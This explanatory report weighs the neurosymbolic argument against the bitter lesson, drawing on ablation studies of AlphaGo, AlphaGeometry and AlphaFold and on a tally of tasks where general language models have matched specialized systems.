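The small networks that learned integration and Sudoku did so without a symbolic engine, but the most famous specialized systems relied on more than learning. AlphaGo searched through possible moves, AlphaGeometry ran a rule engine, and AlphaFold's designers built geometry into its network. Gary Marcus therefore counts these systems as successes for hybrids, not for deep learning alone. Researchers have tested how much the networks contribute by removing or replacing parts of the systems, and the results differ greatly from one system to the next.

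### Marcus's argument

Marcus calls hybrid systems *neurosymbolic* and has argued for them since the 1990s. He applied the argument to Google DeepMind's systems in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* (2024) and again in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025). The argument has four steps:

1. Neural networks learn well from examples but are unreliable on cases unlike those examples. Symbolic programs have the opposite strengths. A program for y = 3x + 2 works for any number, but it can't learn the equation from data.
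2. A machine with general intelligence must be able to learn and to reason reliably, so it needs both kinds of part.
3. AlphaGo, AlphaFold, AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof have both kinds of part.
4. Their success is therefore evidence for combining the two, and against relying on networks alone.

Marcus's evidence that neural networks are unreliable included altered riddles. ChatGPT answered one with the traditional solution, the mother, even though she was dead in the new version. Marcus blamed the error on language models having no way to check their own work. That explanation became harder to defend after Huang and Yang had Gemini 2.5 Pro check and correct its own olympiad proofs.

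Some deep learning pioneers thought hybrids were a mistake. In 2018, Geoffrey Hinton compared them to adding electricity to a petrol engine instead of building an electric car. Yann LeCun objected that training changes each weight slightly and measures the effect on the error, but a logical rule either applies or doesn't, so it can't be changed slightly. AlphaGeometry avoids this problem because its symbolic engine doesn't need training. Marcus was right that Google DeepMind had shown hybrids could work.

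But working hybrids aren't enough to support his conclusion, because a system's success alone doesn't show which of its parts it needed.

### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who won the 2024 Turing Award, holds nearly the opposite view. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he wrote that AI researchers keep building their own knowledge into their systems. This helps at first, but progress then stalls, and the breakthrough comes from a simpler method that uses far more computing power. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, for example, statistical methods beat systems with built-in knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton advised researchers to build in only methods that can discover things, and leave out human ideas about space, objects or symmetries.

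He oversimplifies a little when he presents Deep Blue as a victory for massive search over human chess knowledge, because Deep Blue also had about 8,000 hand-chosen features.

Sutton names two methods that keep improving with more computing power, learning and search. Marcus counts search as a symbolic technique, and so does François Chollet, whom Marcus quotes as saying that AlphaGo was neurosymbolic. Sutton and Marcus agree about what AlphaGo did but classify it differently, so it supports both of their positions. For Sutton, it combined the two general methods, and AlphaGo Zero became stronger when DeepMind trained it without human games. For Marcus, AlphaGo needed a symbolic part to win.

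Sutton and Marcus differ more clearly on parts that contain human knowledge of one subject, such as AlphaGeometry's rules or AlphaFold's geometry. Sutton would expect these parts to help for a while and then become unnecessary, while Marcus would expect future systems to keep needing something like them.

Neither has changed position much since. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, a reprinted *Nature* feature from November 2025, quotes Sutton as saying that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". Most AI researchers seem to disagree with him. In a survey that year by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the vast majority of members who responded said neural networks alone would not be enough to match human intelligence.

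### Taking the systems apart

Three experiments can help show how much a hybrid system depends on its neural network. Removing the network shows what the other parts can do alone. Removing the other parts tests claims about what the network can do alone. Replacing the network with something simple, such as random choice, shows whether its job required learning. A hybrid may fail when the network is removed but still work well with a simple substitute.

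Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, ran AlphaGo Zero's network without its search. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, ran the networks of two chess systems without search. Trinh and colleagues ran AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine without its language model, then with other ways of adding points to the diagram. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, paired that engine with an algebraic method from the 1970s. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* describes HAGeo, a solver with no neural network. Jumper and colleagues removed some of AlphaFold 2's inputs and steps.

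| System and measure | Change | Complete system | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, Go rating | Search removed | 5,185 | 3,055 |
| AlphaZero, chess rating | Search removed | 2,470 | 1,992 |
| Leela Chess Zero, chess rating | Search removed | 2,858 | 2,418 |
| AlphaGeometry, problems out of 30 | Network removed | 25 | 14 |
| AlphaGeometry | GPT-4 instead of the network | 25 | 15 |
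| AlphaGeometry | Older hand-written rules instead of the network | 25 | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | Wu's algebraic method instead of the network | 25 | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry | Random points and a faster engine | 25 | 25 |
| AlphaGeometry | HAGeo's rules and a faster engine | 25 | 28 |
| AlphaFold 2, mean GDT | One of two sequence databases removed | Baseline | 0.4 or 0.7 lower |
| AlphaFold 2 | Both databases removed | Baseline | 6.1 lower |
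| AlphaFold 2 | Final physical clean-up removed | Baseline | No change |

The Go and chess ratings come from separate pools of players, so they are not comparable with each other.

### Go and chess without search

AlphaGo Zero's rating fell by 2,130 Elo points without search. The Elo formula predicts that the network alone would win about five games in a million against the complete system. The formula is unreliable for gaps that large, but the system clearly needed search to reach its full strength.

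The network was still strong by itself. Choosing moves without looking ahead, it was rated only 89 points below the AlphaGo version that used 176 graphics chips to search and beat the European champion Fan Hui. At those ratings, the network should have scored about 37% against that version and about 2% against the version that beat Lee Sedol. It played only other programs in this test, so its level against people is an inference, but a network probably doesn't need search to play Go like a professional. The results are consistent with the claim that it needs search to beat the very best players.

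Silver and colleagues also kept the search and the training games fixed and changed the network's design. A newer design added over 600 points, and merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more. So the network and the search both mattered a great deal, and the credit can't sensibly be divided into percentages, because a better network makes each step of the search more useful and the search corrects the network's mistakes.

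In chess, the loss was 440 to 480 points. The figures in the table are for the systems' value networks, which look one move ahead by scoring the position after each legal move. The policy networks, which pick a move directly, were weaker, at 1,777 for AlphaZero and 2,292 for Leela. The loss from removing search would probably have been greater if the complete systems had searched as deeply as they do in serious matches. Ruoss and colleagues allowed them only 400 simulations per move.

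The main experiment tested how well a network could play chess without searching. The researchers took 10 million human games from Lichess and had Stockfish score every legal move in every position, which produced 15.3 billion scores. They then trained a transformer with 270 million weights, which has the same basic design as a language model, to predict those scores. The program plays the legal move that the network scores highest.

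A neural network that plays chess without search reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It could not have done this by memorizing positions, because nearly every game soon reaches a position it has not seen. It also solved 95.4% of a set of 10,000 puzzles, almost the same as AlphaZero with search. Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions had appeared in its training.

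Against other programs its rating was only 2299. As possible reasons, the team suggested that people resign lost games while programs play on, that programs punish occasional tactical mistakes more severely, and that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable. The network has no memory of its earlier moves, so in a winning position it could switch between plans and never finish the game. To prevent this, the program used Stockfish to choose among the network's top five moves when they all looked like certain wins.

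This is good evidence that a network can play chess at grandmaster level against people with almost no search during the game. It isn't evidence that a network can learn to play that well without search, because Stockfish searched to produce the training scores. At the speed used for those scores, Stockfish had a rating of 2711 and should score about 91% against the network.

Leela's developers later built stronger networks. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes one that plays at grandmaster level with its policy network alone, though it too learned from games played with search. It won all five games against a person rated above 2100, but this is weak evidence of grandmaster strength, since a player rated 200 points above that opponent could win all five about a quarter of the time. The Princeton team's rating of 2987 for a Leela network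 without search is more convincing.

Marcus told Leah Hoffmann, in *Not on the Best Path*, that generative AI doesn't work for "the type of formal reasoning you need in chess". This was a fair description of the chat models of the time, most of which played terribly. If he meant that transformers can't do such reasoning, the chess transformers are counterexamples.

### Geometry without a network

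In January 2024 AlphaGeometry's network looked essential. The engine solved 14 problems alone and 25 with the network. The best substitute that Trinh and colleagues tried, a set of hand-written rules for adding points, raised the engine's total to only 18, even with 250 parallel workers running for an hour and a half. With suggestions from GPT-4 the engine solved 15, so a general model without the special training could not replace the network.

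Three months later Sinha and colleagues showed that an old algebraic technique, Wu's method, performed much better than Trinh's team had found. It turns a geometry problem into equations between coordinates. In the earlier theorem about a right-angled triangle, for example, A can be placed at (0, 0), B at (b, 0) and C at (0, c). The midpoint M of BC is then at (b/2, c/2), so its squared distance from both A and B is b²/4 + c²/4, and the two distances are equal. Unlike the earlier proof, this calculation needs no extra point. Wu's method applies this kind of algebra systematically to much more complicated figures, though its proofs are hard for people to follow.

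Trinh's team had reported that the method solved ten problems when allowed 48 hours for each. Sinha's team used it to solve 15 on a laptop, 14 of them within five seconds, even though they couldn't translate four of the 30 problems into the software's format. The method and AlphaGeometry's engine together solved 21. The method solved two problems that the full AlphaGeometry system had missed, so together they solved 27.

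HAGeo, from late 2025, went further. It draws the figure with coordinates and looks for coincidences. In any triangle, for example, the midpoint between a corner and the point where the three altitudes meet lies on the circle through the midpoints of the sides. HAGeo treats such a point as promising and may add it to the figure. It makes up to 4,096 attempts per problem, each adding points in up to six rounds. It solved 28 of the 30 problems, while adding points at random solved 25.

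The HAGeo team also found that one of AlphaGeometry's 25 proofs was wrong because it assumed, without proof, that three points lay on a line. Excluding that proof reduces AlphaGeometry's total to 24. The team suspected a programming mistake. The error was in a deduction, which the symbolic engine handles, so including such an engine doesn't guarantee correctness if its code has a bug.

Thirty problems are too few for fine comparisons, so the team collected 409 others that are harder on average. With roughly the same number of attempts for each method, AlphaGeometry solved 177, adding points at random solved 204, and HAGeo's rules solved 263. With four times as many attempts, HAGeo solved 287.

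These comparisons were not entirely fair to AlphaGeometry. HAGeo's engine is about 20 times faster, and AlphaGeometry's search on the 409 problems was much narrower than in its original test. A cleaner experiment would run AlphaGeometry's network with the faster engine and compare the results with those from random points on the same engine. AlphaGeometry 2 solved all 30 problems with a faster engine and stronger language models, but its developers changed both at once, so the result does not show how much each contributed.

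The engine needs someone or something to add points, but on problems of this kind that did not require a trained network. A fast engine, many attempts and a simple rule were enough. This does not help Marcus much, because the system that beat AlphaGeometry was entirely symbolic. The gold-medal language models of 2025 had no engine, so a hybrid, a symbolic program and networks alone have all solved olympiad geometry problems. The hybrid's success is therefore weak evidence that hybrids are necessary.

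### What is symbolic about AlphaFold?

Marcus called AlphaFold "a neurosymbolic system" in his interview with Hoffmann. AlphaFold has no rule engine and doesn't search through possible moves or proofs. Without its network, it could only search its databases and list related proteins.

The physical clean-up after the prediction does not improve accuracy, but the databases do. Jumper and colleagues found that removing either of two large sequence collections lowered mean GDT by less than one point, while removing both lowered it by 6.1. Each collection could largely make up for the loss of the other, as could each of the two kinds of triangle update. Most proteins' scores hardly changed, but a few fell by more than 20 points.

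Several other teams in the 2020 contest used one of the same databases as AlphaFold, yet the next best team's typical error was almost three times as large. AlphaFold's success was therefore mostly due to its neural network. Various mechanisms within the network contributed, and no single one explained the result.

AlphaFold's network does have human knowledge built into its design, such as the triangle updates that keep distances consistent. But these constrain ordinary network calculations and do not apply logical rules. Jumper and colleagues note that AlphaFold builds hydrogen bonds well although nobody gave it a formula for scoring them. SimpleFold later came close to the best systems without the triangle updates, as Sutton would have predicted, although it still needed specialized data.

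The word "hybrid" covers very different systems. AlphaGeometry's engine does most of the deduction, and a simple program can do the network's job. AlphaGo needs search to reach full strength, but its network is a strong player on its own. AlphaFold is a neural network with geometry built into its design, and it is a hybrid only if that geometry counts as symbolic. Marcus acknowledges that neurosymbolic AI "is not one thing, but many".

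### Learning from less data

Hybrids may also sometimes learn from much less data, an advantage these experiments don't measure. Scientific American describes work by Jiayuan Mao, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, on answering questions about objects in a picture, such as whether the rubber ball is behind the green cube. A network identified the objects and a symbolic program worked out the relations. By Mao's account, a pure network would need 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy, while the hybrid needed 70,000 and reached 92% with 7,000.

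In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* (2026), Marcus reports a similar advantage in robotics. Researchers at Tufts University tested robots on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a stack of blocks must be moved one at a time without putting a larger block on a smaller one. With three blocks, a hybrid that included a symbolic planner succeeded 95% of the time and the best neural model 34%. With four blocks, which neither kind of system had seen, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and the neural models never did. The hybrid also used nearly a hundred times less energy.

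Marcus notes that this hybrid was built specifically for its task. Sutton could accept all these results, because he agrees that built-in knowledge helps in the short run. He and Marcus disagree about whether it still helps once data and computing power are plentiful.

### Are models that run code hybrids too?

In July 2025 Marcus extended his argument to general models. Models such as OpenAI's o3 can write a program and run it in a code interpreter, which executes it exactly. The interpreter is symbolic, so Marcus counts a model that uses one as a hybrid, and he quotes Chollet in agreement.

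Marcus offered two main pieces of evidence. Apple researchers had found that reasoning models failed at the Tower of Hanoi with eight rings, which takes at least 255 moves, when they had to write out the moves without code. Another group then showed that models did much better when they could write a program to solve it. He also pointed to results from the launch of xAI's Grok 4. Scientific American reports that Grok 4 scored 25.4% alone and 38.6% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 questions by experts in more than 100 subjects.

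A model that uses a code interpreter can reasonably be called a hybrid, but the interpreter does a different job from AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine. That engine contains rules of geometry and solves 14 olympiad problems on its own. A code interpreter contains no method for the Tower of Hanoi and solves nothing until the model supplies one. Good results with code are therefore evidence that exact calculation is useful and that the network can work out what to calculate.

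Results without tools count more directly against Marcus's argument. Grok 4 kept about two thirds of its score without tools, and some of what the tools added may have come from web searches, which supply facts rather than symbolic reasoning. Later that month, language models produced gold-medal olympiad proofs in ordinary language. If the symbolic part made reasoning possible, removing it should have hurt performance far more.

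Marcus argues that reasoning models use symbolic techniques even when they don't run code, since they try several solutions and combine the results. He also suspects that companies train them on data produced by symbolic programs. This is partly right, and AlphaGeometry's network did learn from proofs generated by its symbolic engine. But if training on such data makes a system a hybrid, then Lample and Charton's integration network is one too, because a symbolic program made its training examples. The claim that networks need symbolic help somewhere in their development is very hard to refute, and it is much weaker than Marcus's 2022 claim that deep learning on its own was the wrong tool for reasoning.

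## How often have general models matched the specialists?

General models have overtaken specialized systems in olympiad mathematics but still trail them in chess, Go and protein folding. Researchers have also compared the two in programming contests, medical exams, matrix multiplication and planning, and have looked for a general model that can forecast the weather. General models have matched a specialist in about half the tasks in this report, though that figure depends heavily on what counts as a match.

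### Programming contests

OpenAI's o1-ioi, the model tuned for the 2024 programming olympiad (IOI), did clearly worse than the later o3, even though only o1-ioi had a hand-made procedure for choosing which programs to submit. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* describes the procedure. IOI problems have subtasks, easier versions that earn part of the points. For each subtask, o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs, and the procedure ran them on 256 test inputs that the model had also written. It grouped programs that gave identical outputs, scored each group, and submitted programs from the best groups, starting with the hardest subtask. OpenAI's engineers tuned the scoring on problems from earlier olympiads.

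With 213 points, o1-ioi was in the 49th percentile of contestants. Five months later OpenAI reported 395.64 points for o3 on the same problems. When OpenAI let o1-ioi submit all 10,000 of its programs instead of 50, it scored 362.14, just above the gold-medal line. So part of the gap arose because o1-ioi had written enough good programs for a gold medal but couldn't reliably choose which to submit. o3 probably gained a lot from testing its own programs as it worked.

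Ratings on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, show the same pattern. The general model o1 was rated 1673. o1-ioi, which was built on o1, was rated 1807 without the engineers' procedure and 2214 with it. The procedure added about 400 points, three times as much as the extra training. o3, the next general model, was rated 2724, a larger gain over o1 than the training and the procedure produced together.

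The comparison between o3 and o1-ioi was not quite equal. OpenAI tested o3 after the event, and o3 had newer training data, though OpenAI found no sign that the problems had leaked into that data. o1-ioi was also only mildly specialized, since it was a general model with some extra training.

*How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (Alarifi and Alam, 2026) reports much weaker results for a newer general model, GPT-5.5. The researchers gave it one problem from each of three olympiads, using a medium reasoning setting and allowing a single submission with no feedback. They averaged 81 attempts per problem.

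| Problem | GPT-5.5's average, out of 100 | Average contestant |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner Challenge, 2022 | 67 | 38 |
| Message, 2024 | 31 | 37 to 38 |
| Migrations, 2025 | 25 | 37 to 38 |

GPT-5.5 scored less than half as much as the average gold medallist on the two newer problems. Its scores fell with each newer problem, perhaps because solutions to older problems had been online for longer before its training ended, but three problems are too few to tell. The study measures what a user gets by asking once, whereas contestants had five hours for three problems and up to 50 submissions each, with feedback. A model's score in this contest depends heavily on how many attempts it gets and whether it can test them.

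Special training still helps. The NVIDIA system that outscored every human contestant in 2026 began as a general model, and tuning it for contests raised its score on single attempts.

### Medical exams

Med-PaLM 2 is Google's general language model PaLM 2 with additional training on medical questions. The usual test is MedQA, 1,273 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023) gives Med-PaLM 2's best score as 86.5%. Google announced the model on March 14, 2023. Six days later, researchers reported that GPT-4 had scored 81.4% without medical training. In April they reported 86.1% for GPT-4-base, a version that OpenAI had not released as a product, which is about five questions fewer than Med-PaLM 2 answered correctly. On five other medical tests in the same comparison, GPT-4-base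 scored higher on three, tied on one and scored lower on one.

In November 2023 a general model took a clear lead. Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, raised GPT-4 to 90.2% with a method called Medprompt. It has three parts:

1. For each exam question, a program finds similar practice questions and puts them in the prompt with their answers.
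2. GPT-4 writes the explanations that accompany those answers. For Med-PaLM, Google had asked clinicians to write such explanations.
3. The program asks the exam question several times with the answer options in a different order, and takes the most common answer. This reduces the effect of any preference for, say, option A.

The error rate fell from 13.5% to 9.8%, a reduction of 27%. To avoid fitting the method to the test, the team set aside a fifth of the questions until the end, and GPT-4 did slightly better on those. The method also worked on exams in law, accounting and nursing. GPT-4 still relied on medical data, because it was given practice questions with their correct answers during the test.

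The lead changed again in 2024, when Google's Med-Gemini scored 91.1% using medical fine-tuning and web search, according to *From Medprompt to o1* (2024). It answered only about 11 more questions correctly than Medprompt.

General models have mostly done better in newer tests. *LiveMedBench* (2026) compared 38 language models, and the general model GPT-5.2 scored 39.2%, well above the best specialized medical model. *HIVMedQA* (2025) found that medically tuned models usually did no better than general ones on questions about HIV. It suggested that training on narrow medical texts can reduce the flexibility a model needs for open-ended cases. Specialized training still seems to help small models. MedGemma, a medical model with 27 billion weights, scored 5.9% on LiveMedBench, close to the 6.4% scored by Google's general model Gemini 2.5 Flash.

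*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) used questions that doctors had actually asked, rather than exam questions. Experts compared the answers, and OpenEvidence, a specialized tool for doctors, came first. Whether general models outperform clinical tools is still disputed. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) cites a paper that found general models ahead on benchmarks, and a reply arguing that the benchmarks were too limited to support that conclusion.

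### Fast matrix multiplication

A matrix is a grid of numbers. The ordinary way to multiply two 2-by-2 matrices takes eight multiplications, two for each of the four entries in the answer. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way that takes seven. Take the top-right entry, which is a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. Strassen's method computes it as

a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) + (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂

The two a₁₁b₂₂ terms cancel, leaving the right answer. Computing this entry still takes two multiplications, but the method reuses both products in other entries, which saves one multiplication overall. The saving grows with matrix size. A 4-by-4 matrix is a 2-by-2 grid of 2-by-2 blocks, so applying the method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64.

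In October 2022 Google DeepMind (2022) announced AlphaTensor, which applied AlphaZero's method to finding such shortcuts. It plays a single-player game on a three-dimensional grid of numbers, called a tensor, that records which products the answer needs. Each move chooses one multiplication and subtracts its contribution from the grid, and the game ends when only zeros remain. Fewer moves mean a faster algorithm. Training took a week on 64 of Google's specialized chips, according to *Fast Matrix Multiplication Without Tears* (2023). AlphaTensor cut the number of multiplications for a 4-by-5 matrix times a 5-by-5 one from 80 to 76. In binary arithmetic, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, it cut the number for two 5-by-5 matrices from 98 to 96 and for two 4-by-4 matrices from 49 to 47.

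A specialized search without a neural network soon beat the 5-by-5 result. Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer started from a correct algorithm and made small random changes that kept it correct, until two of its multiplications could be merged into one. Kauers and Wood recall in *Exploring the Meta Flip Graph for Matrix Multiplication* (2025) that this search got stuck at 97 multiplications when it started from the ordinary algorithm, but easily reached 95 when it started from AlphaTensor's 96. Moosbauer and Poole later reached 93.

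In May 2025 Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve, which uses general language models to write programs. A person supplies a starting program and a way to score results automatically. Two Gemini models propose changes to the program, and AlphaEvolve runs and scores each new version and uses the best ones as examples for the next round. For matrix multiplication, the starting program was a standard numerical search. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that 15 rounds turned it into a much better search, which improved the record for 14 matrix sizes. The search found a way to multiply 4-by-4 complex matrices in 48 multiplications, the first improvement on Strassen's 49 in that setting in 56 years. For 5-by-5 matrices, the search tied the record of 93.

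Thirty-one months after AlphaTensor, AlphaEvolve went beyond it by writing its own code, and it is also far more general. Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known result about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time. But it only works on problems whose solutions can be scored automatically, and people did a good deal of the work. For some matrix sizes, the team got better results by adding its own ideas to the starting program. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months working out which constraints and scores would lead it to valid solutions.

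Specialized search methods have also kept improving. Kauers and Wood started their own search from AlphaEvolve's new algorithms and found better ones for some further sizes. Perminov (2026), in *Meta Flip Graph meets Serendipitous Product*, improved the best known count for 207 of the 680 sizes he examined, again without a neural network. General models have started to help with a different part of the problem. *New lower bounds on tensor rank of (n,2,m) matrix multiplication with GPT-6* (2026) concerns proofs that no algorithm can use fewer than a certain number of multiplications. Search programs that only look for better algorithms cannot produce such proofs.

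### Planning

A planning problem describes a starting situation, a goal and the actions available. For example, a truck in Paris holds a package that must reach London, and the actions are loading, driving and unloading. Classical planners are programs that search for a sequence of actions to reach the goal. For years, studies found that language models could not reliably solve even simple planning problems.

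*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested that conclusion on 360 newly generated tasks from eight domains of the 2023 International Planning Competition. Some tasks involved hundreds of blocks to stack and plans of more than 1,000 steps. The language models had no tools, and a separate program checked every plan. Each classical planner had 30 minutes per task.

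| System | Tasks solved | Tasks solved with names scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a winner of the 2023 competition | 234 | 234 |

In the scrambled version, random strings replaced names such as "truck" and "drive". This makes no difference to a planner but removes hints a language model could use. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer tasks than with the original names. Its written reasoning showed that it sometimes recognized a familiar puzzle, but its score also fell little in domains it never recognized, so its planning ability is not just memory of known puzzles.

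Gemini's lead depends on the mix of tasks. It solved 45 more tasks than Scorpion Maidu in four domains and 34 fewer in the other four. Corrêa and colleagues also tested two other planners, and someone who knew in advance which of the three was best in each domain would have solved 253 tasks, eight more than Gemini. The planners ran on a single processor core and often finished within seconds, while the language models needed large clusters of graphics chips. Classical planners are also still clearly better at finding the shortest plan.

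The choice of problems can greatly affect these comparisons. In *SafeGen-LLM* (2026), GPT-5.2 solved all 48 problems in each of two domains, while two classical planners solved between 15% and 65%. The researchers deliberately picked problems that were hard for planners and gave the planners only five minutes for each.

### Weather forecasting

Since 2022, specialized neural networks have beaten the physics-based simulations that weather services rely on. Google DeepMind's GraphCast learned from decades of past weather. It produces a ten-day global forecast in under a minute and beat the traditional forecast on 90% of the quantities tested, according to *ClimateLLM* (2025). Its successor, GenCast, produces a range of possible forecasts with probabilities and was more accurate than the European weather centre's equivalent.

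*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed systems that forecast with language models and found none that matched the specialists at predicting the weather itself. It also cites an experiment in which removing the language model from several forecasting systems left their accuracy unchanged or improved it. Language models do have a role after the forecast, for example in deciding how to respond to a warning. *AFDBench* (2026) tests them on writing the discussions that meteorologists publish with a forecast, using numbers from specialized models.

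The format of a forecast is part of the difficulty. GraphCast predicts the weather at about a million points around the globe. A ten-day forecast of temperature alone, at six-hour intervals, contains about 40 million numbers, which no chat model could sensibly write out one after another.

Microsoft's weather model Aurora is more general than GraphCast in that its developers trained it on several kinds of data about the Earth and then adapted it to separate tasks. It still works only within its field.

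### The count

The table covers every task in this report that has a specialist system for comparison. The lag is the time from the specialist's result to the first result at that level from a general model or, if there is none yet, to December 2026.

| Barrier | Specialist | Best general result | How it matched | Lag in months | Does a specialist still lead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beating the best at chess | Deep Blue, May 1997 | Gemini 4 Carbon, about 2130 on FIDE's scale, November 2026 | Not matched | 355 so far | Yes |
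| Beating the best at Go | AlphaGo, March 2016 | LoGos, professional strength after Go training, 2025 | Not matched | 129 so far | Yes |
| Writing a strong StarCraft bot | Human-written bots, improved over years | GPT-6 Astra's bots, 7% of games won against the top three, 2026 | Not matched | Unknown | Yes |
| Folding proteins without templates | AlphaFold 2, November 2020 | Coding agents, under half of AlphaFold 3's score, December 2026 | Not matched | 73 so far | Yes |
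| Designing protein binders | RFdiffusion, 2023 | GPT-6.2, 10.9% of designs bound, November 2026 | Own code and specialists' tools | Unclear | Unclear, since the targets differed |
| Olympiad proofs | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, July 2024 | OpenAI's model and Gemini Deep Think, July 2025 | Unaided | 12 | No |
| Symbolic integration | Lample and Charton's network, 2019 | Small Qwen models, over 99% on other integrals, 2026 | Unaided | Unclear | Unclear, since the tests differed |
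| SCAN's longer commands | A network with a symbolic grammar, 2020 | code-davinci-002, 99.7%, 2022 | Unaided, apart from a small script | About 24 | No |
| Multiplying nine-digit numbers in a network | Deng's small network, 2024 | o3-mini, about 13 digits, early 2025 | Unaided | Under 12 | No |
| Hard Sudoku | Tiny Recursive Model, 2025 | No puzzles solved by the models tested in 2025 | Own code would be enough | Unclear | Unclear without code |
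| The 2024 programming olympiad | o1-ioi, September 2024 | o3, February 2025 | Own code | 5 | Not on those problems |
| Medical exam questions | Med-PaLM 2, March 2023 | GPT-4 with Medprompt, November 2023 | Unaided, apart from a prompting script | 8 | Disputed |
| Fast matrix multiplication | AlphaTensor, October 2022 | AlphaEvolve, May 2025 | Own code | 31 | Yes, newer search programs on many sizes |
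| Finding any valid plan | Scorpion Maidu, 2023 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2026 | Unaided | About 30 | In half the domains |
| Ten-day weather forecasts | GraphCast, December 2022 | None comparable | Not matched | 48 so far | Yes |

General models matched or passed the named specialist in seven of the 15 rows. They fell short in five, and three are unclear. Five of the seven matches came in 2025 or later.

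The median lag of the seven matches is about a year, but this makes general models look faster than they are, because it leaves out every case in which they haven't caught up. The median of all eleven rows in the table with a usable lag, including the unmatched ones, is about 30 months.

### Why the count is fragile

The table lists famous cases, not a random sample. AlphaGo and AlphaFold became famous because their tasks were very hard, and the Tiny Recursive Model attracted attention partly because large models had failed at the same puzzles. Companies also run thousands of ordinary specialized systems, for instance to detect fraud or read X-rays, and most of them never appear in a published comparison with a chat model. The fraction of seven in 15 is therefore weak evidence about specialized systems in general.

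The fraction also depends on how the rows are chosen. Merging chess, Go and StarCraft into one row for games would raise it to seven in 13. Splitting medicine into exams and clinical questions would add a row where a specialist might do better.

Specialized systems also keep improving. Matching AlphaTensor in 2025 did not mean holding the matrix multiplication records in 2026, and Med-Gemini overtook Medprompt within a year. A general model that reached Deep Blue's level at chess would still lose nearly every game to Stockfish. The table compares general models with the specialist that made each task famous, except in StarCraft and planning, where it uses strong current programs. If every row used today's best specialist, matrix multiplication and perhaps medicine would no longer count as matches.

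Whether a system is general is also a matter of degree. Lu and Bau's chat model folds proteins about as well as SimpleFold, but only after training on folding. LoGos likewise plays Go at professional strength because it was trained on the game. If both counted as general models, the protein row would be close to a match, and the gap in Go would be much smaller. A stricter definition would have the opposite effect, since it might exclude Gemini Deep Think, which had special preparation for the mathematical olympiad, and AlphaEvolve, which needs experts to set up each problem.

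The count would change most if running the specialist system counted as a match. An agent that passes each position to Stockfish plays chess as well as Stockfish, and one that runs GraphCast forecasts the weather as well as GraphCast. Under that rule, general models could match the specialist in almost every row, and the table would show nothing about what they had learned.

### What decides who catches up

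Whether people can write a task as text explains the weather row well, but it explains little else about where general models have caught up. All seven matches are on tasks that can be written as text, but so are chess games, protein sequences and the code of a StarCraft bot, and general models have not caught up on those tasks.

A second possibility is that general models do well when they can easily check an answer. Tests can check a program, multiplying out a proposed matrix algorithm shows whether it is correct, and a simple program can follow a plan step by step to see whether it reaches the goal. AlphaEvolve depends on such a check, and o3 wrote its own. Protein folding also fits, because agents had no reliable way to tell their good predictions from their bad ones. Medical exams do not fit, because general models do well on them without a quick way to confirm a diagnosis. Chess does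 not fit either, because general models do less well at it even though the result of a game is exact and takes almost no computation to determine. AlphaZero could teach itself chess because it used that result in training. Easy checks evidently help, but only if a developer uses them in training or the model can use them while it works.

The best-supported explanation is training data, because researchers have tested it by experiment. Extra training was enough for language models to reach professional strength at Go and match dedicated systems at protein folding. Training on Stockfish's scores brought a network of similar design to grandmaster level against people at chess. Medical knowledge and computer code are plentiful on the web, while weather records are mostly grids of numbers, which are not in a text-trained model's data. The data must also suit the task. Claude Fable 5.2 continues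 protein sequences better than any dedicated open model but does poorly at protein folding without databases.

Developers may choose which training data to supply based on what customers will pay for. Stockfish could score an unlimited number of chess positions for any company that wanted them, yet GPT-5.5 played chess worse than GPT-5.4. Far more customers pay for a chatbot that writes code than for one that plays chess. The list of tasks on which general models have matched specialists may therefore reflect what companies chose to train for more than what their networks can learn. This is compatible with Sutton's argument in *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods win once they have enough computing power, but somebody has to use that computing power on the task.

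With so few cases and several possible explanations, it is easy to find one that fits after the fact. Chess would be a fairer test. If the data explanation is right, a leading general model trained on a large amount of engine-scored chess should play at around grandmaster level unaided, and its other abilities should suffer little if chess is a small part of the training mixture. If the model stayed near 2200, the design of general models would become a more likely cause than their training data.
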